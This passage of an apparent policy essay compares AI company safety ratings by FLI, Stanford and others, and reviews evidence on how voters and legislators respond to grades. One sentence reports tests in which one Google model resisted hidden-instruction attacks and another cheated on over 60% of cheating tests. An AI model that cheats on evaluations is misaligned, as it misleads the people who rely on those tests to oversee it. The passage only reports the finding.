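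Differences in scope can't fully explain the disagreement. FLI's panel graded the frameworks as a separate domain, using SaferAI's evidence, and still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The panel may have read the same passages more generously or given more weight to different ones. Both companies also updated their frameworks between the two assessments, which may have changed the result.

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis has the least in common with the others, because it scores only how models answer requests. A model could rank first by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, even if its developer had no whistleblowing policy and nobody with the authority to stop a release.

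FLI's table contains a milder case. In Current Harms, which relies heavily on tests of model behaviour, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- and Meta got a D-. Meta did better than both in Governance & Accountability, with a D+ to Alibaba Cloud's D- and Z.ai's F. A business choosing a model for customer service might reasonably care more about the Current Harms grades, while a legislator deciding whether companies can police themselves should care more about the governance grades.

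One company's models can differ too much for a single grade to describe them all. In the Gray Swan tests that iAfrica reports, one Google model resisted hidden instructions better than any other model tested, while another cheated on more than 60% of the tests for cheating.

### Differences in measurement

Stanford and FLI both rate companies on whistleblowing but measure different things, so a company could get full marks from Stanford and still do badly with FLI. Stanford awards a point if a company discloses a policy for protecting whistleblowers. FLI considers whether the policy is public, but also grades its quality and the company's record of treating people who speak up. FLI found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

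The ratings show a similar mismatch on security. FLI says it cannot assess security spending, but Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies disclosed the measures they use to prevent theft of the weights, which was enough for a point. Both can be right, since a company can describe its security measures without revealing what it spends on them. But a legislator who read only the Stanford result could easily overestimate the industry's security.

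Simple questions produce more consistent answers. Two members of the Stanford team independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 89.4%. Some of that agreement is chance, since two people who each awarded points at random 40% of the time would agree on 52%. The result is still good, but it is easier to agree on whether a company published something than on whether its plan is any good. FLI asks its reviewers the harder kind of question and keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how often they agree. Outsiders also cannot tell whether FLI has a rater effect, although its reviewers know which company they are grading.

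### Differences in weights

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 in FLI's overall score, but both got a D+ in Existential Safety. A voter who mainly fears losing control of a very powerful AI would see Anthropic ahead in the overall grades, even though the two companies have the same grade on the issue she cares about most. Judging by the letter grades, the largest part of Anthropic's lead comes from Governance & Accountability, where it got a B and OpenAI got a C.

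Different weights would shrink Anthropic's lead over OpenAI much more easily than they would reverse it. FLI puts OpenAI first only in Risk Assessment. OpenAI scored 2.54 there, and Anthropic's C+ means it scored at least 2.3, so OpenAI's lead is at most 0.24. Anthropic leads by an average of about half a point in the other five domains. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic only if Risk Assessment made up at least two-thirds of the overall score, instead of a sixth.

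Weights matter more when companies are almost tied. Z.ai beats Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 overall, and their letter grades differ only in Governance & Accountability, where Alibaba Cloud did better. A rater who gave governance more weight could reverse their order. Otherwise, the weights seem to matter less than what the raters chose to look at. Berg and his co-authors found roughly the same for ESG ratings.

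### Mistral's objection

A company can also object to a rater's whole approach, as Mistral did when it complained that FLI's framework does not suit the way it develops models. Mistral is known for releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Developers of open models deliberately give up some forms of control, so a rater that scores those controls will mark them down.

The objection has some merit. One of FLI's indicators is whether a company prevents users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. Artificial Analysis tests open models without the extra filters a company might run on its own service, because an attacker could run the model without them. These choices are defensible because the risks are real, but they put open developers at a disadvantage.

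FLI tries to make companies comparable in two ways. Its grading scales describe absolute standards, which are meant to hold every company to the same expectations regardless of size or location. It also gives reviewers a section on how Chinese regulation shapes what companies do and disclose, so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American and European assumptions.

Neither answer fully addresses Mistral's point. An absolute standard can still be wrong for a particular kind of company, and the section on China shows that FLI accepts that context matters. FLI also shows reviewers how its domains relate to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and to American state laws, but it describes no equivalent section on open release in its method.

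However, open release explains very little of Mistral's result. If a reviewer counted the nine indicators in Current Harms equally, the one on retraining would make up less than 2% of the overall score. Raising Mistral from zero to an A+ on it would add about 0.08 to its overall score of 0.33, which would still leave it behind DeepSeek's 0.47. Mistral also got an F in Governance & Accountability, and a company that publishes its model weights can still protect whistleblowers.

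Stanford's index is an even better test of whether FLI's framework explains Mistral's low rating, because open developers tend to do well on it. Bommasani and colleagues report that the five developers judged on open models outscored the other eight on average, both overall and in every domain. Yet Mistral got 18 points out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and none of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs. Stanford judged it on Medium 3, a model that Mistral offered only through its own service, so the score is weak evidence of how it documents its open models. But two raters with very different criteria both placed Mistral near the bottom, so FLI's framework is unlikely to be the only reason for its low rating.

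### One standard or several

Stelling and colleagues argue that their scores and the others "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different dimensions of safety. This is persuasive where the ratings differ in scope. Readers learn more from knowing that Meta writes a relatively specific framework and gets an F from FLI's panel for existential safety than from one number that averaged the two. Having several ratings also leaves less safety work unscored, which helps if companies neglect what raters ignore. For example, Stanford asks about protection against theft, while FLI grades the treatment of whistleblowers in more depth.

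Differing ratings also cause problems. A company can advertise only its most favorable rating. IBM can point to its score of 95 from Stanford without mentioning that FLI has never graded its safety practices, and few readers would notice. Companies that want to improve may not know which rater to satisfy, a problem that Berg and his co-authors also raise about ESG ratings. A voter who sees two conflicting grades may conclude that no rater is reliable and ignore both, even if the raters disagree only because one of them read a narrower set of documents.

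The case for having several ratings is weakest when they disagree about facts, such as whether an outside group tested a model before release, how long the group had and who paid for the testing. Conflicting answers to these questions don't improve the debate. A range of ratings is useful when raters disagree about values, such as how much outside testing should count compared with whistleblower protection. Raters could therefore share definitions and evidence while each keeps its own scope and weights. If AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, this would remove more of the confusion than a common set of weights would.

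FLI and SaferAI share some evidence in the Safety Frameworks domain. Both publish the evidence behind their grades, so outsiders can check it. Without those checks, a mistake in the shared evidence could go unnoticed in both ratings, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

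## How voters respond to grades and scores

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which voters see an AI company's safety grade and then say what they think of the company or of AI policy. Pollsters don't seem to ask about the ratings either. The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has sections on trust in institutions and attitudes to regulation but none on safety ratings.

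The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from polls about AI companies, experiments with trust labels on AI products, and older research on school grades and political endorsements. These studies measure different things, so they can seem to prove more than they do. A voter can learn that Anthropic got a C+ without changing her opinion of the company. She can come to distrust AI companies without changing her mind about regulating them, and she can want stricter regulation but vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

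### Knowing the grade

A grade means little to a voter who has never heard of the company. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered US voters which of ten technology companies they had heard of. FLI grades six of the ten.

| Company | FLI grade, Summer 2026 | Voters who had heard of it, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (FLI grades Google DeepMind) | C | 96% |
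| Meta | D+ | At least 92% |
| OpenAI | C | 74% |
| Anthropic | C+ | 47% |
| DeepSeek | F | 42% |
| xAI | F | 15% |

Fewer than half of voters recognised the name of the company with the best grade, even when shown it. Voters seem to have answered honestly, since only 1.8% claimed to know a company that the researchers had made up. The figure for xAI may understate how many people know its products, because people can use its chatbot, Grok, without knowing who makes it. But a headline saying that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh would still have puzzled most readers.

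The voters who recognise these companies are also unrepresentative of the public. Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with a postgraduate degree were 26 points more likely than those with a high school education or less. A rating that reaches only people who already follow AI will miss many of the non-experts it is meant to help.

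Voters' opinions of the companies don't seem to come from safety ratings. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a survey of 1,566 registered voters, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had an average net favourability of +20 points, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI ranged from −20 to −42. Although FLI grades Anthropic higher than Google, voters like Google much more, probably because they judge it by its search engine.

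When the pollsters asked which of the eight companies voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% picked none or were unsure. Google led with 10%. This could help raters, since most voters have no favourite company that a grade would have to turn them against. It could also mean that voters distrust the whole industry and care little about which company is least bad.

News about AI safety can reach a large audience. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The true share may be lower, because people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. The story also came after a summer of hacking incidents and a researcher's public resignation, and a table of grades published twice a year has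 to compete with such news for attention.

### Believing the rater

Voters who see a grade have to decide whether to believe it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the most relevant poll, but it has a stake in the results because it is also the best-known rater. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 69% chose international bodies or AI researchers at universities or nonprofits among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety.

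This suits an index graded mostly by professors. But the question was about general types of sources, and people who trust "AI researchers at universities" might feel differently about a campaigning nonprofit that recruits those researchers.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that one adult in five trusted nobody on AI safety. The share was 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects and 35% among people who had never used AI. The theory of cues suggests that worried voters should be receptive to FLI because they share its concerns, but the 30% of them who trusted nobody may not be receptive to anyone.

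Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about current AI. The 15% who scored lowest trusted university researchers, nonprofit researchers, and AI company executives and engineers equally. These people have the most to gain from a reliable grade because they know the least about AI, but a company's press release may persuade them as much as an independent grade would.

Many people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, liked the idea of a central body issuing the labels. No AI safety rating has that kind of official authority yet.

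The best-known evidence that a cue can replace detailed knowledge comes from a 1988 California ballot. Voters faced five competing proposals on car insurance, some written by the insurance industry and others by consumer groups or trial lawyers. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, testing their knowledge of the proposals and of which ones the industry supported. People who knew little about the proposals but did know the industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters, while people who knew neither voted differently.

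Lupia did not assign anyone to learn the industry's position, so the people who knew it may have differed from other voters in other ways. The setting was also unusually favourable to cues, because everyone understood what insurance companies wanted and the companies took a position on the exact choice voters faced. AI safety grades lack both advantages, since few voters know what FLI wants and they do not vote on whether to choose Anthropic or OpenAI.

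Voters who don't know what an interest group wants often guess wrongly. In *Heuristic Projection*, David Broockman, Aaron Kaufman and Gabriel Lenz (2024) found that Americans interpreting interest groups' ratings of politicians tend to assume that an unfamiliar group shares their own views. A voter who supports abortion rights may therefore count a high score from an anti-abortion group in a politician's favour, and end up more mistaken about the politician than if she had seen no rating.

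Voters could easily make this mistake with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), because its name describes a goal that almost everyone shares. A voter who wants faster AI development could assume that FLI agrees with her and reward the company at the top of its index. She might do the opposite if she knew what FLI campaigns for. Projection would therefore hide the difference that the theory of cues predicts between voters who are worried about AI and those who are enthusiastic, at least until they learn FLI's position.

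An inexpensive experiment could test this by showing three groups of voters the same C+, attributed to a panel of university researchers, to FLI by name, or to FLI with a sentence about its campaigns. If the third group reacted differently from the second, knowledge of FLI's campaigns, which most voters currently lack, would be affecting how they respond to the grade.

### Changing one's view of a company

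Experiments with labels on AI products come closest to testing whether a grade changes what people think of a company. For an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Participants said they would be more willing to trust and use an AI system with a label, and they wanted labels most where the stakes were high, as in hiring.

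Newer experiments show some people a label and others none. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine applying for a job at a company that screened applicants with an AI system called MyJob. Some also saw a label certifying that the system was trustworthy. Everyone then rated on seven-point scales how competent the system seemed and whether they would use such a system.

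| Experiment | Participants | Label | Trust in competence | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and messages | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | As above | With the criteria listed | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, matched to the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity | With the criteria listed | +0.79 | +0.64 |

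(The figures for the first two experiments are adjusted for how well participants said they understood AI, and those for the third are plain differences between averages. Half the participants in the third experiment rated music and television recommendations instead of job and university applications, but the stakes made no clear difference to the label's effect.)

The third experiment deserves the most weight because its sample was the largest and the most like the general public. The label raised intention to use by 0.64 points, about a quarter of its effect in the second experiment. That is still a respectable increase, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but participants had just read an explanation of the label and had nothing else to go on. If only one voter in ten saw a grade and reacted as strongly, the average across all voters would move by about 0.06 points.

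Other researchers have found no effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on certificates for automated investment advice, cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels did not change trust, and a 2008 study in which labels also did not change trust, possibly because participants did not understand them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for certifying AI systems, but says certification may not change behaviour if buyers don't care enough, and is likely to work only alongside other market and policy pressure.

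These certificates are also only ever positive, while most AI safety grades are bad, so an experiment with a graded label is a closer match. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label showing low, medium or high trustworthiness, and others had none. Participants trusted products with better labels more, were more willing to use them, and would pay more for them.

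The labels did not change participants' opinions of the brands when they saw the logos again, without labels, after rating the products. The results were about 25 times more likely if the labels had no effect on brands than if they had one. Pfeuffer suggests that seeing each brand and label together once may not be enough to form an association. Participants also saw 16 made-up brand names in one sitting, so many may have forgotten which brand had which label.

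Pfeuffer's result doesn't show that FLI's grades would fail, because FLI grades companies. The result is more relevant to raters that test models, such as Artificial Analysis. A reader may remember that a chatbot did badly on a safety test without blaming the company that made it, or even knowing which company that was.

Pfeuffer found that people trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with a medium label, as she had in her earlier study of data privacy labels, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025). In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, however, people who had just seen a certified system were less willing to use an uncertified one than people who had seen no label (3.03 against 3.32 on the seven-point scale).

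The instructions may explain the difference. De Almeida and her colleagues told participants that the second system had not received a label, whereas Pfeuffer left the space blank. Pfeuffer's study is closer to the situation of companies that FLI doesn't grade, because nobody announces that a company has no grade. If Pfeuffer's result carries over to voters, they will assume that ungraded companies are about average, so a company that expected a D would benefit from not being graded.

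A rating's format also affects how people respond to it, and researchers have studied this most closely for schools. In *Informing or Shaping Public Opinion?*, Rebecca Jacobsen, Jeffrey Snyder and Andrew Saultz (2014) ran a survey experiment that presented equivalent school results in several formats, including letter grades and percentages. Letter grades produced the widest gap between people's opinions of strong and weak schools. If AI ratings work the same way, FLI's letter grades will make differences between companies look larger than SaferAI's percentages would.

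A newspaper could report Anthropic's results accurately in several ways and leave readers with quite different impressions. FLI ranked the company first of nine, with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4.3 (62%). SaferAI gave its safety framework 34%, also the highest score. "First of nine" sounds like praise, while an American used to school grades will read 34% as a bad fail.

Rankings can also correct people's overly favorable views of institutions they know. For *Relative Performance Information and Perceptions of Public Service Quality* (2016), Samuel Barrows, Michael Henderson, Paul Peterson and Martin West told some participants in a national American survey how their local school district ranked. On average, these participants then rated their schools lower, and their ratings came closer to the districts' measured performance.

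Most people have some affection for their local schools, but few feel that way about OpenAI. Bad grades for AI companies will therefore surprise them less, and the fall that Barrows and his co-authors found may be much smaller. A grade could affect opinion more when voters don't know the company, as with Anthropic, because they have no existing view to weigh against it. All of this assumes that voters see the grade, which the researchers ensured in these experiments.

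### Changing one's view of regulation

Ratings can do little to increase general support for AI regulation because that support is already high. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. In a Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% would put speed first.

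This makes an effect hard to detect. Even if seeing the grades persuaded a quarter of the remaining 20%, support would rise only from 80% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual level of statistical significance, a study would need about 900 people in each of two groups. With 846 people in total, as in de Almeida's largest experiment, the chance would be about 50%.

Researchers would learn more by asking voters about harder choices. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Most of its policy questions presented each option with the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. Researchers could show half the respondents a set of failing grades before asking questions like these. They would then see whether a rating moves people between safeguards and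 a ban, which a simple question about supporting regulation would miss.

Safety grades could shift voters' opinions in either direction, since low grades can alarm voters and Anthropic's lead can reassure them. Low grades may have little effect, because most Americans already doubt the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

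School rankings give some reason to think that grades can change views on policy. Peterson, Henderson and West (2014) report in *Teachers versus the Public* that people who learned how their district ranked became more favourable to some alternatives to it, such as charter schools and vouchers for private schools. But those policies give parents a way out of a poorly performing district. With AI regulation, voters have no such exit and must rely on a legislature, and low grades for companies do not make that legislature more trusted. In the survey by Veleonis, 58% wanted more federal regulation of AI, but 83% did not trust Congress to do it responsibly.

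People who know more about AI tend to want more caution. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 71% of people who scored high on a test of AI knowledge opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of those who scored low. High scorers were also older and better educated, so their knowledge may not be the cause. People who called themselves experts or used AI every day were more open to letting technology companies decide, so "better-informed" voters would not all change their views in the same way.

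Political loyalties can also change how people read a number. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (first circulated in 2013), gave 1,111 American adults the results of a made-up experiment. One version was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

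Many people see that 223 people improved after using the cream and decide that it works. But 75% of those who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to make things worse. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same figures in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. In that version, numerate people did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. They were 45 percentage points more likely to get it right when it suited their politics than when it didn't. The gap for less numerate people was 25 points.

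The finding that numerate people are more biased than others when they read political data has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not replicate it in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*. It is safer to conclude that politics can distort how people read data than that skill with numbers makes the distortion worse.

Letter grades leave less room for this sort of error because readers have nothing to calculate, though someone who dislikes a grade can still dismiss the rater. Americans are also less divided on AI safety than on guns. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep AI safety rules. Opinion could become more divided if a party sided with one company or attacked a rater as partisan, and the grades would then probably persuade half the country less.

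### Voting differently

Official school ratings have affected how people vote on school taxes. Under a 2001 federal law, the United States labelled school districts that missed their annual targets as failing to make adequate progress. Vladimir Kogan, Stéphane Lavertu and Zachary Peskowitz (2016), in *Performance Federalism and Local Democracy*, studied the effect of these labels in Ohio, where districts regularly ask voters to approve school taxes. A failing label made voters substantially more likely to reject the tax, especially in poor communities.

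Kogan and his co-authors also show that voters could not validly infer a district's quality from the label. A district could fail because one group of pupils missed one target, so districts with more groups had more ways to fail. Voters reacted to whether a district passed or failed, and they may have taken money from schools that were doing a decent job. FLI's cut-offs could mislead people in a similar way, as when OpenAI lost the plus on its grade over 0.03 of a point.

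*Do School Report Cards Produce Accountability Through the Ballot Box?* (2016), by the same researchers and also on Ohio, found that poor ratings had little effect on whether school board members kept their seats or on their share of the vote. Voters in a tax referendum answer a single question about the schools, but in a board election they also have to decide whether a particular member is to blame, and many of them know little about the candidates.

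The largest test of information in elections was similarly disappointing. *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (Dunning et al., 2019) reports on Metaketa I, which planned seven coordinated randomised trials in six countries. The research teams agreed in advance how to combine their results, then gave voters information about politicians' performance shortly before an election. Officials stopped the trial in India. Across the other six, neither good nor bad news had a detectable effect on how people voted.

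Those trials took place in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, so the result may not apply directly to American or European voters. But the researchers gave the information directly to voters, and it was about people on the ballot. AI safety ratings have neither advantage. A voter angry about an F for xAI has to find out which candidate would do something about it, and care enough for that to outweigh everything else she knows about the candidates.

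A referendum on an AI law would be the closest equivalent to Ohio's school tax votes. But the grades would describe individual companies, while the law would apply to all of them. Lupia's study of the insurance vote suggests that many voters would look at who was paying for each side's campaign rather than at the grades.

Voters have more direct influence over AI companies through local decisions about data centres, which house the computers these companies depend on. A company needs permission from county boards and state officials, and voters can punish those who grant it. In the survey by Veleonis, 33% of voters said they would oppose a nearby project whatever the details, and half named electricity, water or other environmental concerns. None of the major ratings was designed to address these concerns, so even in these decisions a safety grade such as a C+ may not tell voters what they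 want to know.

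## How politicians and governments respond to ratings

Legislators can act on a safety grade more directly than voters can, by sponsoring a bill, questioning an executive at a hearing or asking an agency to investigate. They also have staff to check the grade, settled political views, and lobbyists who will tell them to ignore it. Researchers have tested how serving politicians handle performance figures and policy research. The experiments below are about schools, veterans and taxes rather than AI, but they show where a grade might lose its influence between reaching a legislator and shaping a new law.

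### Reading figures through politics

Danish city councils are responsible for schools, roads and elder care, and councillors regularly debate whether private firms should provide these services. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) used this debate in their experiments for *The Role of Evidence in Politics*. They invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors, and 954 took part. The councillors first gave their views on private provision. Later in the survey, some saw made-up figures on how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools, and had to say which school did better. To answer correctly, they had to work out that 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other.

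When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. The results changed when the researchers labelled one school public and the other private. Across this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, between 84% and 98% of the councillors with the strongest views answered correctly when the correct answer fit those views, compared with 38% to 61% when it didn't. The lowest figure is worse than guessing. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed a similar bias, so experience in office doesn't seem to protect against it.

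Baekgaard and his colleagues expected more evidence to reduce the bias. In another experiment, they gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures on rehabilitation after injuries, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who liked that conclusion and those who didn't grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the conclusion answering correctly more often, while the others barely changed. Only one of the four statistical tests for a growing gap was significant, so it is safer to conclude that extra evidence didn't reduce the bias than that it increased the bias.

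The Danish results suggest that the 37 indicators behind a letter grade will mainly help legislators who already agree with the rater to make their case, rather than persuade those who dismiss the grade.

Another remedy is to ask politicians to justify their judgments. Christensen and Moynihan asked Danish local politicians and members of the public to evaluate figures on public services, and told some of them to justify their answers. This reduced bias among the public but not among politicians. The researchers suspect that politicians become used to defending a position whatever the evidence. Voters with a strong interest in politics responded most to the request, which suggests that the politicians' resistance comes from the job rather than from the kind of people politics attracts. Asking a legislator at a public hearing to defend her reading of a rating may therefore do very little to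 reduce her bias.

All of this depends on politicians having a position to defend. The Danish researchers chose an issue that councillors had fought over for years. Many legislators have no comparable record on AI safety, so a grade may influence them more now than it will once the parties have taken sides.

### Blame for low scores

Politicians also respond differently to good and bad results. Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan tested this on Danish city councillors in *How Do Politicians Attribute Bureaucratic Responsibility for Performance?* (2017). Councillors who learned that a school had poor results held its principal more responsible for them, while good results had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that voters punish failures more than they reward successes, so politicians have more reason to avoid blame than to seek credit.

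If legislators treat AI companies the way councillors treat schools, xAI's F should get more of their attention than Anthropic's first place. That would give the worst companies a reason to improve but offer the best ones little political reward for staying ahead. However, a school principal answers to the council, so a councillor who sees bad results can raise them with the principal. Most legislators have no such authority over xAI. They can criticize the company in a letter or hold a hearing, both of which are much easier than passing a law.

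### Who delivers the information

A safety grade can't influence legislators who never hear about it, and who tells them may matter. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment in an unnamed American state legislature. A staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus arranged to meet 76 legislators one at a time. For each legislator, Zelizer randomly chose four of 16 bills on veterans' affairs. The staffer explained what each of the four would change and cost, and handed over a short research report, but did not ask for support. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills that the staffer had explained to them and 8.1% of the others, a difference of about one extra cosponsor for every 19 explanations.

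The briefings worked best on bills that legislators were already inclined to support, much as extra evidence did in Denmark. Zelizer also found that legislators took many of their positions from close colleagues. A rating that convinces one respected member could therefore influence others who never read it.

Information could also reduce support. One bill had a serious drafting error when the staffer explained it, but its sponsor corrected the error before the vote. Legislators who had been briefed on the bill were still 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer singled out this bill after the experiment, so the result is weak evidence. But it suggests that legislators who remember a company's D grade from last year may hold it against the company even if it has since improved.

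The caucus staffer had no stake in the bills. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports an experiment in the same legislature the following year that tested whether this mattered. The staffer briefed some legislators, while a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues gave others the same information. The paper also describes three experiments with professional lobbyists for colleges in another state.

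| Who provided the information | How | Legislators in the experiment | Public support measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus staffer (first experiment) | In person | 76 | Cosponsoring | +5 points |
| Caucus staffer (follow-up) | In person | 81, of whom 29 were assigned to him | Cosponsoring | +4 points |
| Veterans' advocate | In person | The same 81, of whom 24 were assigned to him | Cosponsoring | None detected |
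| College lobbyist, 2016 | Email | 210 | Tweeting | None detected |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | 206 | Tweeting | None detected |
| President of a college association | Email | 196 | Tweeting | None detected |

The advocate had worked in the legislature as an intern, knew many of its members, and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, so lack of access doesn't explain why he failed. Camp and his co-authors think legislators may find nonpartisan staff more credible. The comparison is rough because both groups of legislators were small. The staffer's estimated effect was also more than 10 points until the researchers adjusted for his having explained, by chance, more of the popular bills.

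This result is discouraging for FLI because FLI also campaigns. If it applies to AI safety ratings, emailing the index to every member of a legislature will probably change few positions, even if the grades are sound. The grades might have more effect in a briefing by the legislature's own researchers, who would first have to decide whether to trust them.

Other lobbying experiments suggest two more ways to influence legislators, through their staff and through their constituents. In one that Camp and colleagues cite, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by talking to their staff, but only when they took the staff to dinner instead of meeting them in the capitol. In another, a call from an interest group had no effect, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. A grade may therefore have more effect when voters read about it and call their representatives than when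 the rater lobbies legislators itself.

### From information to policy

Cosponsoring a bill is only an early step toward changing policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether presenting research to Brazilian mayors changed their municipalities' policies. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors who were due to attend a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter described trials showing that such letters lead more people to pay. The researchers checked 15 to 24 months later whether each municipality was sending the letters.

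Of the municipalities whose mayors received no invitation, 32% were sending letters. Attending the session raised a municipality's chance of sending letters by 10 percentage points. Since 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, the effect of an invitation was closer to 4 points.

The same researchers ran a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, about programmes for young children. The officials predicted how much such a programme would improve test scores, then could buy the result of a real study with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they offered the equivalent of about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their predictions towards it, and moved them further if the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their predictions, but on average the officials showed no tendency to favour results that confirmed their existing beliefs.

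The Brazilian and Danish experiments set different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The Brazilian officials received the result directly, while the Danish councillors had to work it out from a table. The Danish experiments also used an issue that divides left from right. A letter grade on AI safety is closer to the Brazilian experiments in both respects, at least while AI safety remains less partisan than public services are in Denmark.

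However, the reminder letters were an unusually easy policy to adopt, because they cost little and a mayor could order them without winning a vote. An AI law needs a majority and has well-funded opponents. Mayors also learned at the session exactly what to do, whereas a grade doesn't specify an action. Hjort and colleagues concede that a plain recommendation might have worked as well as the research. A rater that wants new laws may therefore make more progress by publishing a draft clause on outside testing than by refining its grades.

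### A ranking that governments worked to climb

The World Bank's Doing Business index is the most famous example of a ranking that changed laws. From 2003, the Bank published an annual report on how easily a small or medium-sized firm in each country could register property, pay taxes and deal with other regulations. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the index grew from five indicators in 133 countries to 12 indicators in 190 countries, and ten of the 12 counted toward an overall ranking.

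The World Bank had no explicit authority over business regulation, yet governments changed their rules to climb its Ease of Doing Business ranking. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue in *The Power of Ranking* that governments responded because a ranking changes how foreign investors or voters see a country, and their reaction gives its government a reason to reform. The index was also by far the most prominent of its kind, so a government with a bad rank couldn't easily point to a better rank in another index.

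Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted his country to reach the top 50 of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, and officials from several ministries worked together to raise its position. India climbed from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Some of the effort probably focused on Delhi and Mumbai, because the Bank based India's score on those two cities alone. Faster permits in Mumbai would raise the score even if nothing changed for firms in other cities, such as Patna.

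It is hard to show that the ranking caused reforms like India's, because governments also cut red tape for other reasons, such as pressure from lenders or the beliefs of the party in power, and those reforms would raise a country's rank too. Doshi and colleagues therefore used several kinds of evidence. They analysed media coverage and data on regulatory changes, and found that governments responded to being ranked in public. They also studied the Indian effort from the inside and found officials organising their work around the index, which would be hard to explain if the ranking merely reflected reforms that India had already planned.

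Neither the media coverage nor the Indian case can completely rule out other causes. Doshi and colleagues had more control in a survey experiment with professional investors, and found that a country's rank affected how the investors saw opportunities there. This supports the first half of their explanation, that the audience pays attention, but it doesn't show how much money the investors would have moved or whether a government would have noticed.

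The Bank published two editions of its data before it started ranking countries overall, which allows another possible check. If countries reformed faster after the rankings began, the rankings probably had an effect beyond that of the data alone, although a worldwide trend toward deregulation in the same years could produce the same pattern.

### How the index ended

Economists had doubted the World Bank's Doing Business rankings for years. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the ranking against Chile's socialist government, and then withdrew the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, thought his conspiracy theory was probably wrong but still did not find the numbers credible.

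Two years later, Bank staff reported irregularities in the data, and the Bank suspended the index in August 2020. An internal review found improper changes to the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate who was responsible.

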